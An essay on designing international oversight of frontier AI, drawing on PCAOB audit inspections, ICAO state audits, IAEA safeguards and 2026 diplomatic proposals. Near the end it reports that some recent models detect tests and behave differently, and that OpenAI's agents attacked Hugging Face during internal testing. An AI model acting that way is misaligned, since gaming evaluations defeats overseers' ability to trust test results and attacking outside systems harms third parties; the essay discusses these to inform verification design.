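CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the four largest American firms improved so quickly. It puts the probability of such a drop in deficiency rates happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year. The inspection reports also appeared months later than the previous year's, on unusually scattered dates. The firms may have persuaded the new board or the SEC to delete findings, though the post says this is speculation.

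If inspectors had become more lenient with everyone, the non-US network firms in the table should have improved too, and they didn't. So either American audits really improved, or inspectors became more lenient only with American firms. Audit regulators worldwide reported problems in 35 per cent of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This makes a sudden transformation in American auditing somewhat harder to believe. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was trying to identify the causes.

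He had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019 (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)). That alone is not evidence of favouritism, and a regulator needs people who understand auditing. But the law keeps disputes over draft findings secret, so the public can't check whether anyone intervened. Congress probably could check, and from January Democrats will control the committees that might demand the drafts.

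The best-documented failure is the leak of inspection plans to KPMG. In 2015 the firm, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors would examine. Over the next two years, people still at the PCAOB passed on more. KPMG staff used the lists to review the working papers of finished audits before the inspectors saw them. An employee's report exposed the scheme in early 2017, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and cheating on internal training exams. Although the PCAOB had competent inspectors and full legal access, its inspection results for a time partly reflected how well KPMG had prepared for them.

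### Inspecting the verifiers of AI developers

The verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have the same conflict of interest as auditors. A body like the PCAOB could routinely inspect their work and publish the results, which should increase $p$, the added chance that a lenient verifier loses its licence. Suppose the inspectors re-examine a share $r$ of assessments, recognise a lenient one with probability $d$, and then revoke the licence with probability $w$. Then

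$$p = r \times d \times w.$$

With $d = 0.6$ and $w = 0.5$, checking every assessment gives $p = 0.30$, which only just matches what a verifier with a single client stood to lose by being strict in the earlier example. Checking one assessment in three gives 0.10, which would deter only verifiers with more than three equal clients. The PCAOB has to work from a sample, but an inspector of AI developers could check every assessment, since a dozen developers with two assessments a year would produce only 24. At the PCAOB's 2025 average of about $510,000 of budget per audit reviewed, checking all 24 would cost roughly $12 million. Each AI assessment would surely cost more to review, but even several times that total would be affordable.

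$w$ is the harder number to raise. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large audit firms from five to four, and those four now audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the market value of American-listed companies, so a regulator can't easily close another. If only three organisations can competently examine a frontier model, revoking one licence may leave several developers without a verifier. Inspectors would then need milder penalties that they would be willing to use, such as fines, bans on individuals and published findings that name the verifier.

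Inspectors would also have to keep different information secret. There would be no list of selected files to leak, since every verifier would expect every assessment to be checked, but inspectors would have to protect their choice of which tests to repeat and which staff to question. Barring former inspectors from working for a verifier or developer for two years would reduce the temptation to trade that information for a job, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

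Countries could find it easier to agree on inspecting verifiers than on inspecting developers. The EU could require, as a condition of sale, that a developer's verifier open its files to European inspectors in California, preferably alongside American ones. The inspectors would need the verifier's tests, results and reasoning, but usually not the model's weights. The US government could still object that the files might reveal trade secrets or ways to attack a model. A secure reading room in the United States would address much of that concern, provided the inspectors could choose which files to read and question the people who wrote them.

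## Civil aviation: auditing states instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation but does not inspect companies. Each state licenses and inspects its own airlines, and since 1999 ICAO has audited the states to see whether they do this properly.

International civil aviation relies on mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept another state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's standards. Without this requirement, an airline flying to thirty countries might need thirty licences for every pilot. But for half a century nobody systematically checked whether each state's rules met the standards, or whether the state enforced those rules.

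### How ICAO scores a government

The auditors cover eight areas: aviation law, the organisation of the national authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports. In each area they look for the parts of a working regulator, such as a law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, enough trained staff, regular inspections and a way to make airlines fix problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors used 790 standard questions from 2022 to 2024. A state's score is

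$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{satisfactory answers}}{\text{questions that apply}} \times 100.$$

If 700 questions apply to a country that builds no aircraft, and the auditors are satisfied on 490 of them, the country scores 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so keeping training records counts as much as making a dangerous airline comply. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It also issues a "significant safety concern" when it finds an urgent danger. ICAO (2025) reported that nine of these concerns remained open in six states at the end of 2024.

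Anyone can compare states' scores by area in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. The world average reached 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO, but states differ widely. The Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* gives Oman's score as 95.95 per cent, up from 60.47 per cent in 2020, when it ranked 133rd. States are also better at writing rules than at enforcing them. At the end of 2024, they averaged 78 per cent on having the necessary aviation law and 57 per cent on resolving safety problems they had identified. In western and central Africa, the average for resolving problems was only 36 per cent.

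A score can also be many years old. ICAO carried out 15 audits and six smaller validation missions in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At 15 audits a year, auditing every state once would take almost 13 years. States postponed seven activities that year, and ICAO depends on governments to lend it many of its auditors. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the organization's new head of monitoring wants to explore time limits for old results.

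### How a bad finding costs money

ICAO can't ground an airline. Pressure to meet its standards comes from countries with large aviation markets, and the United States began applying it before ICAO's audits existed. After a Colombian airliner crashed near New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, visited 12 countries to check whether their authorities followed ICAO's standards, according to an FAA order. It made the visits a permanent programme in 1992. Like ICAO's audits, the programme assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines rather than the airlines themselves, as described in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

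The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, but they can't add new ones or carry an American partner's flight code, as the International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1* explains. Since 2013 the FAA has dropped inactive countries from its list, so the rating covers mainly countries whose airlines have or want American business.

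The EU goes further. Since 2006 it has published a list of airlines that may not fly there at all, and it can ban every airline that a particular state licenses. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began to readmit them in 2009 and lifted the last bans in 2018. The Commission decides on bans after consulting experts from the member states.

Thailand felt the effects of an ICAO finding for ten years.

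| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO's auditors find serious weaknesses in how Thailand licenses its airlines |
| March 2015 | Japan and South Korea stop Thai airlines from adding flights |
| June 2015 | ICAO publishes a significant safety concern |
| October 2015 | Thailand replaces its regulator with a new Civil Aviation Authority |
| December 2015 | The FAA moves Thailand to Category 2 |
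| October 2017 | ICAO lifts its concern after Thailand has re-examined its international airlines |
| April 2025 | The FAA restores Category 1 |

Japan and South Korea did more immediate damage than the FAA, because Thai Airways had already ended its last American route by December. ICAO's finding gave both countries a reason to act without sending their own inspectors to Bangkok. The Thai government then changed how it regulated aviation, which foreign inspections of individual airlines would not have achieved.

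The method is also crude, since well-run Thai airlines lost business because their government had neglected safety oversight. A downgrade can also help foreign competitors. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, US airlines could add flights across the border but Mexican airlines couldn't. There is no good evidence that the FAA downgraded Mexico to help US airlines, but a country that has lost business to them will wonder whether it did.

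The FAA tried to soften the process in 2022 by letting countries at risk of a downgrade fix problems informally first. It suspended this policy two years later, saying the policy had confused those involved, according to Aviation Week. Private warnings can get problems fixed faster, but they leave passengers booking flights without knowing that the FAA has found a problem.

### Whether the audits make flying safer

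ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number that would have occurred at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. The actual number is far lower. But aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same period, and ICAO itself credits several causes, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

Changes in states' scores are slightly better evidence. Among states that ICAO audited more than once in the decade to 2024, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. States seem to respond to the audits. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. These missions check whether a state has corrected the faults found in the earlier audit, so the rise shows that Nigeria did what the auditors asked, but not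 how much safer its flights became.

Accident records can't settle the question for a single country, because fatal accidents are rare. In 2025 airlines operated 38 million flights and had four fatal accidents, which killed 387 people, 260 of them in one accident. Most states will have no fatal accident in a given year whether their regulator is good or bad. The evidence for ICAO's audits is therefore weaker than the evidence for the PCAOB's inspections. Audits of AI regulators would be hard to evaluate for the same reason if they aimed to prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

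### The 737 MAX

Thailand's regulator was weak, but relying on another state's regulator can fail even when that regulator is one of the best in the world. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Foreign authorities examined selected features and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In October 2019 a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had not fully understood what the software did.

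China grounded the MAX on 11 March, while the FAA was still publicly saying that the aircraft was airworthy. Britain and the EU closed their airspace to it the next day. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

Foreign authorities also stopped relying on the FAA to approve the repair. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review and test flights and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX two years later. EASA's director said the agency would examine more American designs independently. Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work.

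ICAO's auditors could hardly have caught the fault, because they check whether a state has qualified engineers and a sound procedure for certifying aircraft, but don't repeat the certification themselves.

A second examination is useful only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose the home authority misses one serious fault in ten, and a host authority that repeats only the most important tests misses four in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault only 4 times in 100. But if both rely on the manufacturer's description of the software, and it is wrong, the second examination adds very little. For AI, a host authority that accepts most of a foreign examination should still run its own tests on whatever is new in a model, and the developer should have to tell the host authority about late changes.

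The groundings are also somewhat encouraging. Dozens of countries overrode the American regulator within three days, and they needed no treaty vote because each controlled its own airspace. But they were responding to two visible disasters, and most airlines had other aircraft to fly.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would apply the aviation model to frontier AI. The organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that had written them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still examine the developers. The proposal does not cover military AI.

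In one version, a certified state would issue three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying any model above a computing threshold, with $10^{24}$ operations as an example, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk;
- for companies that use large amounts of computing power to train models;
- for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

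Members would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop selling advanced chips to those jurisdictions. Suppose a Brazilian company designs a medical device using a model trained in an uncertified country. The company would have to switch models or lose its customers in every member state, even if Brazil were certified.

A country would gain from joining when

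$$mX > C,$$

where $X$ is its yearly profit from exports that involve AI, $m$ the share of that profit at risk in member states, and $C$ the yearly cost of meeting the standards. If $X$ is $10 billion and $C$ is $500 million, membership pays once more than 5 per cent of the profit is at risk. Early members would gain little this way, but each large market that joined would raise $m$ for everyone outside. For small countries, the organisation could lower $C$ by monitoring companies on the government's behalf, though the government would still have to impose the penalties.

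Trager and colleagues suggest, as an option, making the import and export restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, a government that wants to punish a rule-breaker has to persuade others to share the burden. With this condition, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that the condition could also make the system fragile, because if one important market left, others might follow. They cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that agreements on trade and finance did better. That finding supports the emphasis on market access, although it doesn't show that an import ban would work for software.

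Leaving developers to their home regulators is also meant to protect technical secrets. Frontier states fear that international inspectors, like those who visit nuclear sites, would pass these secrets to rivals. The organisation would still need some of this knowledge to write good standards. For example, a computing threshold becomes too high as training methods improve. Regulators could estimate that improvement by comparing the computing power used for different models with their test results, without seeing the methods. If even this revealed too much, a state could recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, but other states would then have less reason to adopt it.

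### Few developers and very large states

ICAO audits nearly every state because nearly every state has airlines. Frontier developers are concentrated in so few countries that Peruvians would learn very little about the models they use from a certificate for Peru. An audit of the United States, China, Britain and France would cover most of the important developers. The auditors could also learn less from a sample, because a regulator that supervises three companies may do well with two and fail with the third. The auditors would need to see the regulator's work on each company, which would again raise the worry about secrets.

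The proposal looks more useful for influencing where developers might move next. If strict rules in California led a developer to consider training its models in a country with no regulator, the loss of export markets would be a good reason to stay. The licences for data centres would matter most in that decision.

Countries also disagree about what safe AI requires, and Trager and colleagues would certify countries only once enough agreement existed. But ICAO's method suggests that the work could start sooner. Many of its questions concern the regulator, and governments could ask them about AI before they agreed on how dangerous any model was. The answers in early December 2026 would have looked something like this:

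| Question | United States, federal level | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does an authority have a mandate to examine frontier developers? | No, CAISI's work with them is voluntary | Yes, the AI Office |
| Does the law give officials access? | Only under general laws, such as consumer protection | Yes to documents and models, but no explicit right to interview engineers about them |
| Does the authority have enough qualified staff? | No dedicated supervisory staff | About 38 people work on AI safety |
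| Can it make a developer fix a problem? | Only under general laws | Yes, but it has announced no such order |

The United States would clearly fail. Other countries would then have to ban goods whose makers had used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Those goods might by now include a good share of their own exports. Few governments would likely keep such a ban for long.

Even ICAO has trouble getting a large state to comply when that state has little left to lose. In 2022 it issued a significant safety concern about Russia, which had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad. The concern was still open at the end of 2024. Sanctions had already closed Western airspace to Russian airlines, so the usual threat of restricted access had no force.

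A milder penalty would be easier to use against the United States. Members could publish the audit questions it failed and require extra tests on American models until Congress created a competent regulator. That would delay American developers without taking existing models away from their users.

### Accountability through governments

ICAO answers to an Assembly of its member states, which normally meets every three years and elects a 36-member Council. The Council appoints the Secretary General, whose staff run the audits. Authority therefore passes through six delegations, from voters to a parliament, a minister, the minister's delegate to the Assembly, the Council, the Secretary General and finally the auditor. A citizen who thinks ICAO scored her country too generously can complain only to her own government, which probably doesn't want a lower score.

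This distance matters less than it would for the bodies in earlier sections, because ICAO doesn't supervise the companies. The inspector who checks a Portuguese airline works for a Portuguese authority, and the Portuguese parliament can summon the minister responsible. An international audit can even strengthen that accountability. Members of parliament seldom know whether their aviation authority is any good, and a published score of 57 per cent for resolving safety problems gives them something to ask about. The best reason to audit AI regulators is that countries could learn from a shared body of experts without making their own inspectors less accountable to voters.

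It helps only the people who elect the regulator, though. Someone in Lima still couldn't question American officials about OpenAI. But if a public audit showed that those officials lacked the power to inspect the company, she could press her own government to restrict its models.

Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states with and without frontier developers, and to technical experts and civil society. They leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. Powerful states might demand permanent seats or more votes as a condition of joining, and each such concession would make it harder to refuse them a certificate.

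The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, started with even less representation. The leading industrial countries created it in 1989, and in June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Nauru, Panama and the Philippines, none of which were members. FATF members told their banks to take special care with customers from those places, and most of the listed governments changed their laws within a few years. Julia Morse (2019) found that later listings also led countries to criminalize terrorist financing sooner, partly because banks and investors reacted to the lists.

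The lists worked, at least in changing laws, but the people they harmed had no say in them. When foreign banks avoid a listed country, its small businesses and families who receive money from abroad can lose services. Regional bodies have since given most non-members a part in the reviews, and the FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. It has never listed the United States, even though its reviewers gave the country the lowest possible rating in 2016 for transparency about who owns companies.

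An AI organisation that began as a small club could treat outsiders the same way. Board seats for countries without frontier developers would protect them only if they could vote on certificates, since losing a certificate could shut a country out of most of its export markets.

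## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the proposals to copy it for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna since 1957, sends its own inspectors into power stations, fuel factories and laboratories to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. ICAO, by contrast, audits governments and leaves them to inspect airlines. The IAEA has about 180 member states. Since 2023, politicians and researchers have discussed copying it for AI, because few other international bodies have the right to inspect dangerous facilities.

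### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept the IAEA's checks, or **safeguards**, on all their nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency. The checks then run roughly in this order:

1. The state reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of every facility that holds any.
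2. Each facility keeps accounts of what arrives and leaves, and the state sends regular updates to Vienna.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has moved the material.
4. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain. The Director General takes unresolved problems to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
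5. The Board can find that the state has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The basic calculation resembles stocktaking in a shop:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}.$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. If inspectors then measure 517 kg instead of 520, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The cause could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the unaccounted-for amount is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter.

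### How eight kilograms sets the work

The agency defines a **significant quantity** as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could possibly make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors traditionally aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. They allow three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, because a state would need time to extract it.

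The significant quantity also determines how many containers they open. Suppose a store holds $N$ equal containers, and someone would have to empty $d$ of them to get one significant quantity. To keep the chance of missing every emptied container at or below $\beta$, inspectors must check about

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right).$$

With 100 containers of 2 kg each, $d$ is 4, and inspectors need 44 checks to keep the chance of missing the theft to 10 per cent. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, $d$ would be 2 and they would need 69. Critics have long wanted a lower significant quantity, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

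Accounting works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras, samples and their own instruments in the pipework.

The agency's safeguards system is cheap, partly because much of the nuclear material stays under seal for years and the states do the bookkeeping. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in about 190 states and made about 3,000 inspections and other verification visits, with roughly 300 inspectors. It spent about €160 million of its regular budget on this work, a quarter of what the ECB charged its large banks for supervision in 2025.

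The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. North Korea is the only country that joined it as a state without nuclear weapons and then built a bomb. Safeguards deserve some credit for that, although many states also had allies to protect them or did not want a bomb.

### What Iraq hid and Iran closed off

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement and passed its inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA visited regularly, but in buildings its inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA's inspectors had checked what Iraq declared but had little means of finding undeclared work.

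The agency's main response was the **Additional Protocol**, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. If a state has refused it, the agency can confirm that declared material stayed in peaceful use but can't say with the same confidence that the state has no undeclared material.

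A state can also withdraw access it has given inspectors. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In early July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required its national security council to approve inspections, and the remaining inspectors left.

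Some inspectors returned to Iran in August 2025, but by November they had still not seen the bombed sites. The agency's last estimate, from the day of the first attack, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month, but they had not done so for five months.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran that the Security Council had lifted under a 2015 deal. The deal allowed for this, and no permanent member could veto it. The sanctions returned in September but did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. International inspection depends on the state's consent even when a treaty authorizes it.

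### Thirty-five governments and no citizens

Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of the Board's 35 members, mostly the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. The Board appoints the Director General with the conference's approval. In a country with a Board seat, authority therefore passes from voters to an inspector in five steps. Voters choose a parliament, which supports a minister, who sends a governor to the Board in Vienna. The Board appoints the Director General, who employs the inspector. Most countries have no seat in a given year, and their path through the General Conference is one step longer.

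Member states also control the IAEA's funding. They allowed the regular budget almost no real growth between 1985 and 2003, and the United States pays about a quarter of it. A member state's parliament can press its government to contribute more, but it can't summon an inspector to testify.

A citizen who suspects that her government is hiding a nuclear laboratory can write to the IAEA, which may use the information, but she has no formal right to an investigation or a reply. She also can't read most of what the agency knows. It publishes a yearly statement of its overall conclusions, with lists of the states they cover, but only governments receive the detailed report on problems in individual states.

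The usual defence of the agency's secrecy is that it helps inspectors gain access. A government will open a fuel plant more readily if rivals can't study the layout afterwards, and the air strikes on Iran are unlikely to have eased that concern. But this argument justifies withholding floor plans and the location of material much better than it justifies withholding the fact that a state turned inspectors away. For many years the agency's reports on Iran have reached the press within hours, and Iran kept admitting inspectors for most of that time. An AI agency could keep test methods and security weaknesses secret and still publish which developers it had examined, what access it had asked for and who had refused.

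### Belfield's agency for computing hardware

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal on this model. Its International AI Agency would have the IAEA's three tasks of writing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. Access to computing power and training would give poorer countries a reason to join. The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, unlike the bodies that certify jurisdictions.

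The proposed AI agency would begin with the tests that national AI safety institutes already run, and turn the methods the institutes agree on into common standards. Its staff would then compare what companies publish with what they promised. Later, the staff would monitor data centres remotely, and finally visit them to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

In one technique for remote monitoring, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't respond in time. The auditor learns that someone is using the chip, but not what for, which protects the company's secrets.

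A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on states by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would trace it from owner to owner. This looks feasible because few companies make the necessary parts. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the controlled nuclear goods he considered.

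He also answers three common criticisms. Some critics say that states don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and he replies that testing will supply the evidence. Others say that software is too intangible to inspect, but he points out that training AI takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, since most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

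His second reply is the strongest, but he accepts that the case for his agency becomes much weaker if developers find ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power, or spread the training over many small sites. His first reply looks less convincing after 2026, because that summer's intrusions gave governments plenty of evidence and they still drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Twenty-two signatures

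On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has expertise it can trust. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

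Press counts of the signatories differ, but the launch list is clear.

| Who signed | For |
|---|---|
| Head of state or government | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain |
| Foreign minister | Bahrain, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates |
| President of the Commission | The European Union's executive |

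That makes 22 people, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries. The difference could come from counting Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight.

According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. Nearly all the leading frontier developers are based in the first four, so the governments that signed could give an inspector access to almost none of the companies the statement is about.

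They also committed to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil liberties group in Berlin, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants Europe and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the time, but governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and enforcement in Brussels would do little for Kenya.

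### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

Two days after the launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Trump administration does accept narrower arrangements, and in the same month it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents.

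China took the opposite position to Kratsios in the Council. It had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible seat. But China has not publicly offered to let a global organisation inspect companies like DeepSeek.

Other governments wanted a part in writing the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their speeches from the same week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that rules for a technology affecting every state must be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa demanded the same for Africa, and Turkey's president called for a UN convention. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

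However, these countries don't all favour inspection. Nigeria's vice president rejected "paranoia" about AI, Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Many of them worry at least as much about being shut out of AI as about being harmed by it. Belfield's proposed ban on chip sales to uncertified states would confirm their fear of exclusion unless the agency backed its promise of shared benefits with substantial funding.

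*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) makes a related case against Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate their rules and deny advanced chips to adversaries. Ryan argues that verification has to reach wherever the danger is, including rival states, and that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He notes that governments designed the IAEA's safeguards for rivals as well as friends.

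The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. They choose which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union, the main Cold War rivals, wrote rules that applied mainly to other countries.

### Paris in November, Bridgetown two weeks later

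The UN has two new AI bodies, neither of which can carry out inspections. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all governments together. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never before taken part in a discussion of AI governance. He welcomed the September statement and repeated its request to explore an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

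On 9 November six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris that cites the September statement. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a public collection of findings that are safe to publish, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies also agreed to some independent testing, to early warnings and to shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and that nobody has explained how to enforce the promises.

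The Paris signatories left oversight with national authorities. This was a step away from an IAEA for AI, but it brought in France and two of the leading American developers, none of which had joined the September statement.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight. He wants national approaches that work together instead of one uniform system. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and reports no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor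 will have to pursue the framework.

In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris declaration. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley wanted similar protections for small countries, saying that Barbados should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought and that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A contractual right to switch off a system would need no inspectors, but it would not stop an agent that someone else is running.

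By early December no government appeared to have started formal negotiations on the institution that the September signatories asked the UN to explore.

### Where AI differs from plutonium

An AI agency could count chips as the IAEA counts plutonium. It could take the number of chips in a data centre at the start of the year, add deliveries, subtract removals and compare the total with a physical count. Confirming that plutonium is in its declared place shows that it is not in a bomb, but a chip can be used to train a dangerous model without being moved. Once training ends, anyone who obtains the model's weights can copy them onto ordinary storage, which a register of chips will not detect.

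Tests of AI models are also less reliable than nuclear samples, because some recent models detect a test and behave differently. A piece of plutonium gives the same reading whether or not the plant expected a visit. Ryan concedes that verification has always been hard for biological and cyber threats. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons, after a decade of work on it. AI may be closer to those threats than to nuclear material in how hard it is to verify.

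The largest training sites are hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of today's advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellite images would show such a site, and electricity companies would notice its demand. Smaller sites would be easier to conceal, and inspections can miss nearby activity. In Iraq, inspectors visited a site for years without learning what was happening in the next building.

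Moreover, the trouble so far has come from known sites rather than hidden ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own internal tests. Chip inspectors could have counted every processor in OpenAI's data centres and found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, they would have needed to read the agents' messages and question the engineers, which is closer to what bank supervisors do.

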